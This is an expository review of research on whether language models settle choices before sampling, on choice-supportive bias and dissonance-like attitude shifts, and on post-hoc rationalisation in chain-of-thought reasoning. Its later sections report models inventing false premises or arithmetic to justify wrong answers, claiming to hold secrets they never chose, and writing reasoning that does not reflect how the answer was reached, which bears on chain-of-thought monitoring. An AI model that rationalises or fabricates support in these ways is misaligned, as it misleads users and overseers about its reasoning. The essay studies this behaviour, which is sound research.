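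A late signal may not reflect a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied puzzles in which a model names several candidates before choosing one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. Another probe, trained at the same position to identify the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, when chance was 18.6%. So a probe that seems to detect a decision may be detecting the candidate the model is about to name. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about exam questions, however, the final answer was easier to detect than the candidate it was about to name. The problem also matters less for Cox and colleagues, because their probes read the activations before the reasoning began, when the model wasn't about to name an answer.

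### Secrets that do not exist yet

A secret number should be the easiest choice for a chatbot to make in advance. Games of twenty questions suggested that a chatbot hasn't picked an object when it says it has, and newer tests support this.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had models choose a secret word, then copied each game after four turns. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal the word. In others, they asked separately about each of five words that fitted the clues, to see whether the model would say it was the secret. A model passed if it said yes only to the word it had revealed.

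| Model | Only the visible chat kept | Private reasoning also kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% |

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that no model that relies only on the visible chat can do better. If two words fit everything said so far, the model's probabilities for its next reply are the same whichever word is supposed to be the secret. When the two words require different replies, the model can't reliably give the right reply for both. Private reasoning avoids this problem only because the model has already sampled the word there, where the user can't see it.

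*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* reports the newest test, five games of bulls and cows played with ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026. The player guesses a five-digit number and learns how many digits are right and how many are in the right place. In every game, ChatGPT said it had picked a number but contradicted itself, for the first time between turns 4 and 7. In one game, its answers had ruled out every number except 73685, but when the researchers guessed that number, ChatGPT said that only two digits were in the right place.

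Perfect consistency wouldn't have proved that a number existed either. The researchers simulated a host with no secret number whose answers always fit at least one remaining number. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against a host that had picked a number at the start. As with Pólya's urn, the record of the game looks the same whether the number was chosen at the start or emerged during play.

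A choice becomes stable once it enters the text. Shkolnikov told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later, they gave answers spread over the ten options. In another version, Shkolnikov picked an option by sampling and wrote it into the history, and the models' later preference followed it in about 99% of branches. Sampling created the choice in these games, but they are an extreme case because a model has little reason to favour one secret over another.

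### Seventeen or fifteen

Models favour some numbers even when every number is an equally good answer. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30. With one wording of the prompt, 17 had a probability of 0.60 and 15 had 0.40. Changing the activity of one neuron just before the answer lowered 17 to 0.49 and raised 15 to 0.51. Because the model always output its most likely token, its answer changed from 17 to 15.

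Both answers begin with the digit 1, and Huang and Liu had stopped the edit before the model processed that digit. The visible text was identical when the model chose between 7 and 5 as the second digit. The runs still differed in the stored activations from the position before the answer, and swapping all the affected activations between the edited and unedited runs also swapped their second digits. So the model's state before it writes the first digit already influences the second.

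This state contains a set of odds. Without the edit, ordinary sampling at temperature 1 would still produce 15 about four times in ten, and the number would not be settled until the model sampled its second digit. The edit also came from outside the model, so it doesn't show that the odds can differ between ordinary runs with the same text.

Huang and Liu chose this prompt because the edit changed its answer. Across the 18 prompts they tested, the median odds between 17 and 15 were almost 400 million to one, compared with about 1.5 to one here. When they tried a slightly stronger edit on a new wording, the odds of 7 over 5 as the second digit fell from about 56,000 to 39,000 to one, and the model still answered 17.

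The neuron isn't the usual source of the preference for 17, either. Huang and Liu recorded its activity when the model could pick any number and when they asked for a uniformly random one. Swapping the two values moved the model's probabilities only about 1% of the way from one prompt's pattern to the other's. Huang and Liu don't settle where the preference comes from.

### Lopsided choices and close ones

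The amount that chance contributes to an outcome has an exact measure. Let $O$ be the final outcome, such as the animal a model names, and let $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ be the tokens it samples after a prompt $x$. If the text determines the outcome, then

$$H(O \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(O;\, Y_t \mid x, Y_1, \dots, Y_{t-1})$$

The left side is the entropy of the outcome before the first token. Each term on the right is the average information that one token adds about the outcome. If the left side is close to zero, the outcome is almost fixed before sampling starts, but if it is large, the outcome must depend on at least some of the draws.

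Grok named the octopus in all ten of Schwitzgebel's fresh chats, so its entropy for that question was probably close to zero. Gemini named the octopus seven times and the dolphin three times, which suggests an entropy of about 0.61 nats, nearly as high as a fair coin toss. Qwen3-4B's entropy was 0.67 nats when it chose between 17 and 15 with the first wording, and about 0.0002 nats when it chose between 7 and 5 with the new wording. How nearly a choice is decided before sampling can therefore depend on the model and the wording, even for the same kind of question.

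This also explains how the probe results fit with forking tokens, where sampling one different token leads the rest of a run to a different answer. Probes do best on questions where one answer is much more likely from the start, while a likely alternative token can change the answer only if it is still undecided. A close choice can be hard to notice because the one uncertain token may sit among hundreds of near-certain ones.

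The fixed-utility view easily explains lopsided choices, but so does the random-draw view if post-training has left one character with nearly all the weight. The views lead to different predictions about what happens after a close choice. To test whether an early draw changes a model, an experimenter should therefore plant an option that the model could easily have drawn.

### A settled topic is not a settled preference

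A model that reliably writes about pizza may not prefer pizza to other foods. The prompt asked for an example of a food, and the easiest example to produce need not be the one the model would choose if offered pizza or sushi. Similarly, there is no need to assume that Qwen3-4B values 17 more than 15.

Post-training can also concentrate a model's answers without giving it a reason to favour them. Asvin G. and Lindsey cite work by Park and colleagues (2025) showing that two common reinforcement-learning methods can lower entropy even when the rewards are random. Random rewards can't teach a model that pizza is better than sushi, but training on them could still make it name pizza more often.

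Even an answer that a model gives almost every time may depend on how the question is asked, as "octopus" did when Schwitzgebel asked for a second favourite first. To find out whether a model prefers pizza, a researcher would have to offer it a choice between pizza and other foods in several contexts and check that it kept choosing pizza.

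## Does making a choice change later preferences?

Psychologists have asked this question about people since 1956, when Jack Brehm, a student of Leon Festinger, ran the first free-choice experiment. Brehm had people rate a set of household products, choose one of two to take home, and then rate the products again. On average, the gap between the two ratings widened in favour of the chosen product, a change psychologists call the spread. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains the spread as a way to relieve the discomfort of conflicting thoughts. For example, someone who has turned down a good toaster can feel better by deciding that it was worse than they first thought.

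Dozens of similar experiments followed. According to *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018), nobody challenged them on mathematical grounds until 2010. That year, Keith Chen, an economist, and Jane Risen, a psychologist, argued that a spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change, because ratings are imprecise and choices reveal preferences that the ratings missed.

Suppose someone's real liking is 7 out of 8 for a toaster and 5 for a lamp, but they happen to rate both at 6. They then choose the toaster over the lamp. When they rate the items again, they make new errors, and on average the ratings come out at 7 and 5. The toaster's rating has risen by a point and the lamp's has fallen by a point, although the person likes each as much as before. Chen and Risen also had some people complete both ratings before choosing. A choice can't affect a rating that came before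 it, but the ratings of the chosen and rejected items still moved apart.

A simpler version of the experiment, used with monkeys and children, has the same problem. The experimenter finds three items that the subject seems to like equally, offers A or B, and then offers the rejected item or C. If the subject takes A and then prefers C to B, rejecting B may have made it less attractive, or the subject may have had a slight order of preference all along. A ranks above B in three of the six possible orders (ABC, ACB and CAB), and C ranks above B in two of those three. If all the orders are equally likely, a subject who chose A will then choose C two thirds of the time without any change in preference.

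In 2015 Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Fei Shi found an error in Chen and Risen's proof. The theorem holds in a special case, but stable preferences don't always produce a positive spread. Suppose people rate a clock at 7 and a radio at 6, but they really like the clock only half a point more. If 60% take the clock, its lead over the radio shrinks from 1 to 0.5 in the second rating, so their average spread is −0.5. The 40% who take the radio have an average spread of +0.5, which makes the overall average −0.1. The free-choice design is still flawed, but a positive spread across many experiments remains some evidence of a real change.

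A better remedy is to make the first choice random. In 2010 Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan had people choose between holiday destinations whose names they couldn't see. People later rated the destinations they had picked more highly, but not those a computer had picked for them. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Georg Granic later reported a large preregistered experiment with money lotteries and real payments. They effectively randomised the first choices without deceiving anyone, and found no effect of choice on later preferences. Perhaps preferences are less likely to change for lotteries with known odds and prizes than for holidays, but the human evidence is less secure than decades of positive results suggest.

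### Why models allow a cleaner test

A model's sampler supplies the randomness that psychologists have to contrive. People who choose the toaster differ from people who choose the lamp, often in ways that no rating picks up. But if a researcher copies one unfinished text many times, and the model adds the name "Finch" in half the copies and "Wren" in the other half, the copies were identical until that draw. The effect of the choice on a later preference for Finch is then simply

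$$P(\text{Finch later} \mid \text{Finch sampled}) - P(\text{Finch later} \mid \text{Wren sampled})$$

If the model reasons before choosing, the copies must start after the reasoning, because different reasoning could affect both the choice and the later preference.

The researcher can also erase the model's choice, replace it with another, or credit it to someone else. Nobody can make a person forget a choice they made a minute ago. The researcher has to make the replacement in the text itself, because a model that is only told it chose the other option usually detects the error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) does include a case in which the model accepted the error and produced arguments for it.

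Finally, reading a model's confidence from its token probabilities leaves nothing in the text for the model to remember.

### Seeing an earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers. For Ban Pa Sak, for example, the options were 16.8 and 25.3. Gemma was right about three quarters of the time.

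Gemma then answered each question again. The second prompt either showed its first answer or had "xx" in its place. The prompt also included advice that the researchers had invented and attributed to another language model. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it or was blank, and the prompt listed the adviser's accuracy as one of six levels from 50% to 100%. Gemma answered every question under all 36 combinations.

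Overall, the model's second answer differed from its first in 32.5% of trials when it couldn't see the first one, and in 13.1% when it could. These rates varied widely between kinds of advice. The 12% in the table below is an estimate from the other figures.

| Advice | Answer changed, first answer hidden | Answer changed, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | close to 0% | 0% |
| Blank | about 12% | 0% |
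| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |

The middle row is the most relevant because blank advice contains no new information about the city. When the first answer was hidden, a "change of mind" in this row only means that Gemma answered twice and the answers differed. When the first answer was visible, Gemma never changed it in 12,000 trials.

Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma's confidence in an answer by the probability it gave to the answer's letter, rescaled to match how often it was right on a separate set of questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on average. Blank advice gave Gemma no new information, so its confidence should not have changed. Its confidence was too high by 0.001 when the first answer was hidden and by 0.210 when it was shown.

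This rise in confidence, from 0.75 to 0.96, is large. It would be reasonable if an independent adviser who was right 89% of the time had agreed with Gemma, but Gemma had only seen its own answer again. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias, which means becoming more confident in an option, or liking it more, because one has chosen it.

The same experiment also found nearly the opposite fault. Suppose Gemma is 75% confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks a. By Bayes' rule, Gemma's confidence in b should fall to

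$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.3}{0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 0.56$$

With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to contrary advice 2.58 times as strongly as Bayes' rule prescribes. In this example, a reaction that strong would lower its confidence to about 0.27. Even when the prompt said that the adviser was right only half the time, no better than chance, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. Advice that agreed with Gemma's first answer had almost exactly the effect that Bayes' rule prescribes.

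Gemma gave too much weight to its own answer when it could see it, and also to any objection to that answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential.

The bias towards a visible answer also appeared in three other models, which the researchers tested on fewer questions.

| Model | Drop in changed answers when the first was visible | Rise in confidence |
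|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | probabilities unavailable |

In GPT-4o, the bias was much weaker after contrary advice than after blank advice. With blank advice, the model changed 35.2% of its answers when it couldn't see its first answer and 0.7% when it could. With contrary advice, those figures were 87.9% and 83.8%.

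### Copying, context and authorship

Models often repeat text from their context, but Gemma must have been processing the question, not just copying its first answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested for copying by asking Gemma which of two numbers was even, a question it could always answer correctly. When they replaced its answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, but it changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time.

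This rules out blind copying, but not a milder tendency to repeat an answer when nothing is obviously wrong with it. Gemma kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, though some of those trials included advice supporting that answer. The test also used questions with an obvious answer, but a tendency to repeat would matter most when the model was unsure.

Another possible explanation is that models rely more on information in the text than on knowledge stored in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the text. Gemma changed 33.2% of its answers when the first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was shown. This bias did not differ significantly from the bias for real cities, which is good evidence against the explanation. However, a recent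 answer is easier to find than one line in a list of 400, and this may account for some of the bias.

Kumaran and colleagues then credited the first answer to another model of similar size and unknown accuracy. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. The bias had disappeared, so Gemma wasn't simply anchoring on any answer it could see. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias came from a tendency to stay consistent with its own answers.

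This is the wrong way round as a response to evidence. Gemma's first answer came from the same weights and the same question, so seeing it again should give Gemma no new information, whereas another model's answer is at least partly independent. An ideal reasoner would ignore its own earlier answer and give the other model's some weight, unless it had reason to think that model was no better than chance. However, the prompt's remark about unknown accuracy may have discouraged Gemma from relying on the other model, and there was no such remark about Gemma itself. A fairer comparison would describe both in the same way.

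The result is a problem for the simplest no-agent explanation of why a model might come to favour the name Finch. That explanation is that words already in the text become more likely, which should happen whoever chose the name. A defender of the no-agent view can reply that the text also contains the words "another LLM", and that people in the training data stand by their own answers more often than by a stranger's. That seems right, but it means the model's probabilities depend on who appears to have made the choice, so a description that leaves out the chooser would miss something useful.

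### Confidence is not liking

Someone who becomes more confident about a city's latitude has changed a belief, not a preference. A person who thinks utilities are fixed can therefore accept everything Kumaran and colleagues found about Gemma and classify it as bad reasoning about facts.

Gemma's belief may not have changed. The researchers measured its confidence as the rescaled probability that it would give a particular answer. If Gemma tends to repeat itself, that probability will rise even if it is no more confident about the city. The rescaling can't correct for this because the researchers based it on first answers, when Gemma had nothing to repeat.

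A researcher could test whether Gemma's belief has changed by asking a different question that depends on the same fact. After Gemma has answered 25.3, the researcher could ask whether Ban Pa Sak is further north than a city at 20 degrees. A real change in belief should affect the new answer, unlike a habit of repeating a letter. A preference for consistency might also affect it, so the researcher would need another case where Gemma could bet on the truth without openly contradicting itself.

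Liking is harder to judge than confidence because there is no correct amount of liking. It is a mistake to become surer of a latitude estimate without new evidence. But if someone can't decide between two flats, rents one on a coin toss and grows fond of it, they haven't made a mistake and may well be happier.

### Essays about Vladimir Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to an attitude. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then rate his leadership, impact on Russia, economic record and vision on seven-point scales. In control runs, it wrote about the normal distribution instead. Before it gave the ratings, they told the model that these were an unrelated task and asked for its true perceptions, regardless of the essay.

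In a first study of 150 runs, the ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay. The second study had 900 runs and varied whether GPT-4o seemed to have a choice. In half the runs, the researchers told it to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that they already had more essays of one kind, so the other kind would be more useful. Psychologists use this method on people, who tend to write the essay the experimenter wants while feeling that they chose it.

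The ratings below are in standard deviations from the overall average. An effect size is the difference from the control runs divided by the typical variation within a group.

| Essay | Rating, no choice | Rating, nominal choice | Effect size, no choice | Effect size, nominal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 | 1.37 | 1.83 |

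Measured against the control runs, the shift was about a third larger in both directions when GPT-4o was nominally given a choice. Roughly three quarters of the shift occurred even when it had no choice. Most theories predict that people's attitudes change little or not at all after they write an essay on orders, and Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that their no-choice result is unusual by human standards.

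The researchers describe the effect sizes as enormous compared with those in human experiments. This comparison overstates the model's shift, because runs of a single model probably vary much less than people do, and less variation means a larger effect size for the same shift. The change in ratings was still considerable. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing the favourable essay than after choosing the hostile one, and his impact on Russia two points higher. Repeats with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi confirmed the result.

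Lehr and colleagues tested whether the effect of choice arose because GPT-4o wrote better essays when it could choose, and then found them more persuasive. They had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

Lehr and colleagues accept that a positive essay may make later text more positive simply because it is in the model's context. They argue that this effect should not depend on whether the model chose the essay, so they take the extra shift after a choice as evidence of something that functions like a human self. But the sentence offering the choice is also in the context, and a freely chosen essay is stronger evidence of its author's opinions than one written on orders. A model that infers from the text what kind of author is writing should therefore shift further after a choice,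 even if it has nothing like a self.

The random-draw view explains the extra shift quite well. It explains the much larger shift after an order less well, since people who praise Putin because they have to are not especially likely to admire him. In that case, the essay's arguments may have persuaded the model, or the essay's tone may have carried over into the ratings.

Neither study isolates the effect of a sampled choice. In the second study, the prompt steered the model towards one essay, so the study compares two ways of assigning a task. A closer test would use a prompt that leaves GPT-4o about equally likely to choose either essay, let it sample one, and compare the ratings that follow each choice.

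### Does it matter who wrote the text?

In the letter *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) rejected the comparison with human dissonance. They repeated the first Putin study three times, adding a condition in which the user supplied the essay. One repeat used the chat interface, another used the programming interface, and the third put the whole exchange into a single block of text, with labels for who had written what. In all three, the ratings followed the essay, whether GPT-4o or the user had written it.

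Cummins and colleagues also object to treating context effects and effects of selfhood as alternatives. Everything in a model's context can affect its output, so any change in behaviour between two prompts is a context effect. Even small changes in formatting can have large effects, so the words "freely choose" could make a difference without anything like a self.

Their repeats are good evidence that an essay can shift the ratings even if the model didn't write it. They don't show that authorship never matters, because an effect can exist in both conditions and still be larger in one. The repeats also didn't include the second study, so the extra shift under nominal choice remains unexplained.

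In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had said from the start that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance and that their results don't indicate sentience. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the letter's claim about evidence.

The letter also appears to conflict with the Gemma results, because GPT-4o's ratings followed an essay's view of Putin whoever wrote it, while Gemma stopped favouring an answer once the prompt credited it to another model. But an essay of about 600 words can give many reasons to admire or dislike Putin, and those reasons can influence a reader as well as a writer. The answer "b" gives no reasons. Gemma can learn from it only that someone chose b, so it matters a great deal who that was.

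A researcher could test this explanation by replacing the essay with one sentence announcing which side it would take, attributed either to GPT-4o or to the user. If the explanation is right, authorship should then matter more, and the ratings should shift mainly when GPT-4o appears to have made the choice.

The way a prompt conveys authorship may also matter. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judged their own work more leniently when the layout of the conversation implied that they had produced it, but hardly more leniently when the prompt only said so. For Gemma, though, stating that the answer came from elsewhere was enough to remove the bias. Perhaps telling a model that it didn't write a text affects its judgment more than telling it that it did.

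Statements about identity can have large effects in other settings. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes models that favoured job candidates or technologies aligned with the model they identified as, even when the prompt had given them a false identity. This suggests that the preference depends on the identity a model appears to adopt in the text, not on which weights produced the words.

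### Options with no right answer

Names, gifts and pets suit this question better than latitudes, because nobody can be wrong about which they prefer. There is some evidence that choice-supportive bias extends beyond facts. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models tasks adapted from human research. Some tasks tested memory, where people tend to credit the option they chose with good features it didn't have, and others tested evaluation. The models could be biased towards their first choices in both.

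The closest thing to Brehm's experiment is a simulation by Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*. They used Gemma 2, an older Google model, to play participants with their own personalities and childhood memories. Each participant rated three products, such as an air fryer, a desk lamp and an instant camera, on an eight-point scale, chose between two of them to take one home, and then rated all three again. The initial ratings of those two products were within a point of each other in the hard condition and at least three points apart in the easy condition.

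One version of the participant, the plain model, just continued the story. The others first worked through a series of prompts based on a psychological theory. The Festinger version looked for conflicts among its attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, and then resolved them. The Aronson version, named after the psychologist Elliot Aronson, did so only when a conflict threatened its view of itself as moral or competent. The Bem version, based on Daryl Bem's idea that people infer their attitudes from what they do, worked out what kind of person it was and what such a person would do. The table gives the average change in the rating of the chosen product.

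| Participants | Hard choice | Easy choice |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original study | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Festinger version | 1.18 | 0.15 |
| Aronson version | 1.55 | 0.29 |
| Bem version | 1.45 | −0.50 |
| Plain model | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The three theory-based versions provide little evidence about what models do by themselves, because Matyas and colleagues kept adjusting them until they reproduced the human results. The Festinger version's instructions also included the claim that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it. The researchers wanted to find out what each theory needs to work, not whether language models have dissonance.

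The plain model is more informative, and it showed only a small rise of 0.20 after a hard choice. With 50 simulations and a standard error of 0.14, that result is compatible with no effect or with one of nearly half a point. Chen and Risen's objection also applies, because no group rated the products twice before choosing. Even a clear rise could have meant only that the choice revealed preferences the first rating had missed. The hard condition also included an extra sentence about the participant's dilemma, which could itself have affected the ratings.

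The plain model's attitudes didn't shift in two other classic experiments either. In the first, Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to praise a boring task. In the second, participants spent ten minutes expecting to eat a dead earthworm and could then choose to measure it instead. People often eat the worm anyway, as though they had come to terms with eating it.

Gemma 2 kept its opinion after telling someone that a dull task was fun, which is a little surprising given how readily GPT-4o changed its ratings of Putin. The models and the tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that a brief white lie contains much less to persuade a model than an essay full of arguments. Gemma 2 was also playing a character whose opinion of the task was already in the story.

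Models clearly tend to stand by answers they can see, but there is much less evidence that they come to like an option because they chose it. The experiment on latitudes could test this with a few changes. A researcher would replace the cities with a choice that the model finds nearly even, such as whether to name a program Finch or Wren, and let the model sample one. The researcher would then copy the run, keeping the choice in some copies, swapping in the other name in others, and stating in the rest that a coin flip had decided. Later, the model would rate both names for a different program, where it could change its mind without contradicting itself or redoing work.

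If the model gave higher ratings to whichever name was in the text, that would be evidence against fixed utilities. If it did so even when a coin flip had picked the name, the choice could not simply have revealed which character the model was writing as.

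## Do models invent reasons for choices already made?

If a model samples the name "Finch" for a program and someone asks why, it will probably reply that the name is short and easy to type. That reason applies equally to "Wren", and a random draw decided between them. People also give reasons like this. *Aligning to Illusions* recounts a 1970s experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the pair's position, and they explained their choice by differences they thought they had noticed.

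A reason produced a choice if the choice would have been different, or at least less likely, without it. Suppose a travel assistant recommends the train from Paris to Lyon because the user hates airports. If a researcher deletes that remark and the assistant recommends a flight, the remark mattered. After settling on the train, the assistant may add that the seats are comfortable. Even if this is true, it's a rationalisation if it had no influence on the choice. If the assistant adds that the journey takes forty minutes, when it takes about two hours, it has made a false claim to support its recommendation. Anyone can check the journey time in a timetable, but finding out whether a reason produced a choice usually means changing something and running the model again.

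### False support for a wrong answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered a question wrongly and then made up facts to support the answer. They asked both models 1,500 yes/no questions of three kinds: whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a certain state had attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. More than 95% of the time, both models began with "yes" or "no". ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 17% correctly.

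Every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims when shown them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The researchers called this hallucination snowballing, because one early mistake led to others that the model would not otherwise have made.

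The order of answer and reasoning matters because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. Testing whether a large number is prime takes many steps in sequence, so a model that has to begin with "yes" or "no" is partly guessing. After "no", the natural continuation is a pair of smaller factors, but if the number is prime, any pair the model gives will be wrong. If the model writes out its working first, it can use each result in the next step and base its answer on all of them.

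When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the error rate fell to zero for senators and to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved snowballing. A mistake in the reasoning can have the same effect as a wrong answer at the start. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three onward flights when it had two, and then invented the third.

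The percentages are hard to interpret because all the questions of one kind had the same correct answer. Every number was prime, for example, so a model that tended to answer "no" would do badly whatever it knew about arithmetic. Each follow-up check concerned a false claim, so the same tendency would have made the model look good at spotting its mistakes.

Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 barely changed the error rates, so the wrong first word was usually a likely one, not an unlikely one picked by chance. So although snowballing shows how an early answer affects later claims, it's a poor example of a close choice that chance decided.

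Answering first does not always hurt performance. For models that don't reason before they answer, *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to improve performance by telling the model to state its answer immediately and then justify it. The justification comes after the answer and can't affect it, so any gain must come from the instruction itself. Perhaps a model told to justify its answer is more likely to pick one it can justify.

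### Reasoning after the answer has settled

Many newer models reason before they answer, but they may still settle on an answer internally and then write reasoning that appears to lead to it.

Cox and colleagues could often use probes to detect a model's answer before its reasoning began. They also pushed models towards wrong answers and examined the resulting reasoning. One model had to judge whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible. It stated a true premise and answered correctly without the push, but when pushed, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player, which supported its wrong answer. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Strong pushes often produced reasoning with both faults.

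When the model invents a premise, that is good evidence of rationalisation, because the push changed its argument as well as its final answer. A conclusion that doesn't follow from the model's argument is weaker evidence, because the researchers were still pushing when the model wrote its answer. They also tried the method on one reasoning model, where the push rarely changed the answer.

Larger reasoning models seem to settle on an answer early when a question is easy and late when it is hard. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B as they reasoned. They also had another model check whether the reasoning so far had reached an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probe was often right long before the other model could detect an answer in the text. On a question about the meaning of "New World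 Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the beginning, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader both started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the two improved, with 0 meaning that they improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1's mismatch was 0.42 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.01 on the science questions, while GPT-OSS's was 0.44 and 0.23.

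Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which an answer settles. They cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and made it answer at once. If $p_i$ is its confidence in whatever answer it gives after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

The rise was usually abrupt. In maths problems solved by GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This model reached the boundary after 43% to 68% of its reasoning, depending on the task, and Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23%. The researchers had left out questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, so easy questions can't explain these results.

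To test whether the later text mattered, they altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning about competition maths problems, either before or after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Altered up to the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the model could still read the correct working above the later numbers when the researchers altered them. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the later text did affect some of the answers.

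Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared nine open models' internal signals with their written reasoning at every step. They checked whether the model already gave the correct answer a fairly high probability internally, and whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they counted, the internal signal hardly changed while the text continued to deliberate. Replacing the text of such steps lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from no change. The measure tracks only the correct answer, so it is less informative when a model settles on a wrong one.

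*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) seems to point the other way. It reports how likely models were to give their final answer after reading a tenth of their reasoning, two tenths and so on. In nearly all the models, this probability kept rising towards the end, whereas it would have stayed flat if the model had settled on its answer at the start. But the curve is an average over many questions, and it would rise gradually even if each run settled in a single jump, provided the jumps came at different points. Both results are therefore compatible with models that need their reasoning up to a certain point and then keep writing.

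What models write after the boundary isn't necessarily rationalisation. A real check can confirm the original answer, as when someone adds up a restaurant bill twice and gets the same total. A recheck that changes the answer would often count as reasoning before the boundary, so the rechecks after it are mostly ones that found no mistake. A fairer test would be to plant a mistake before the boundary and see whether the model's later checks catch it.

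Boppana and colleagues found some evidence that a model's written expressions of doubt track its internal uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5% otherwise. When it answered a question about Python, it corrected itself in writing at about the same point as the probe's prediction changed. Across many runs, however, the researchers found no consistent order in which internal and written changes occurred.

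Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that researchers keep using written reasoning for monitoring and communication, but not treat it as an explanation without further checks. That seems right, because the reasoning is often necessary for the answer, but reading it is not enough to learn which parts the answer depended on.

### Defending a choice one never made

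People will readily explain choices they didn't make. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), forty people looked at pairs of photographs and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead.

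People noticed 11% of the swaps immediately and another 9% when they rated the two faces. In a further 13%, they said afterwards that something had seemed odd. In the rest, they accepted the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it, which psychologists call choice blindness.

The swaps also affected later choices. When people saw the same pairs again, they repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time if there had been no swap and 56.6% of the time if there had. After a swap they hadn't noticed, they repeated it 43.8% of the time, so they more often picked the face they had first turned down. At the end of the experiment, they rated every face separately on a ten-point scale. They rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the other if there had been no swap, and 0.2 points higher if there had.

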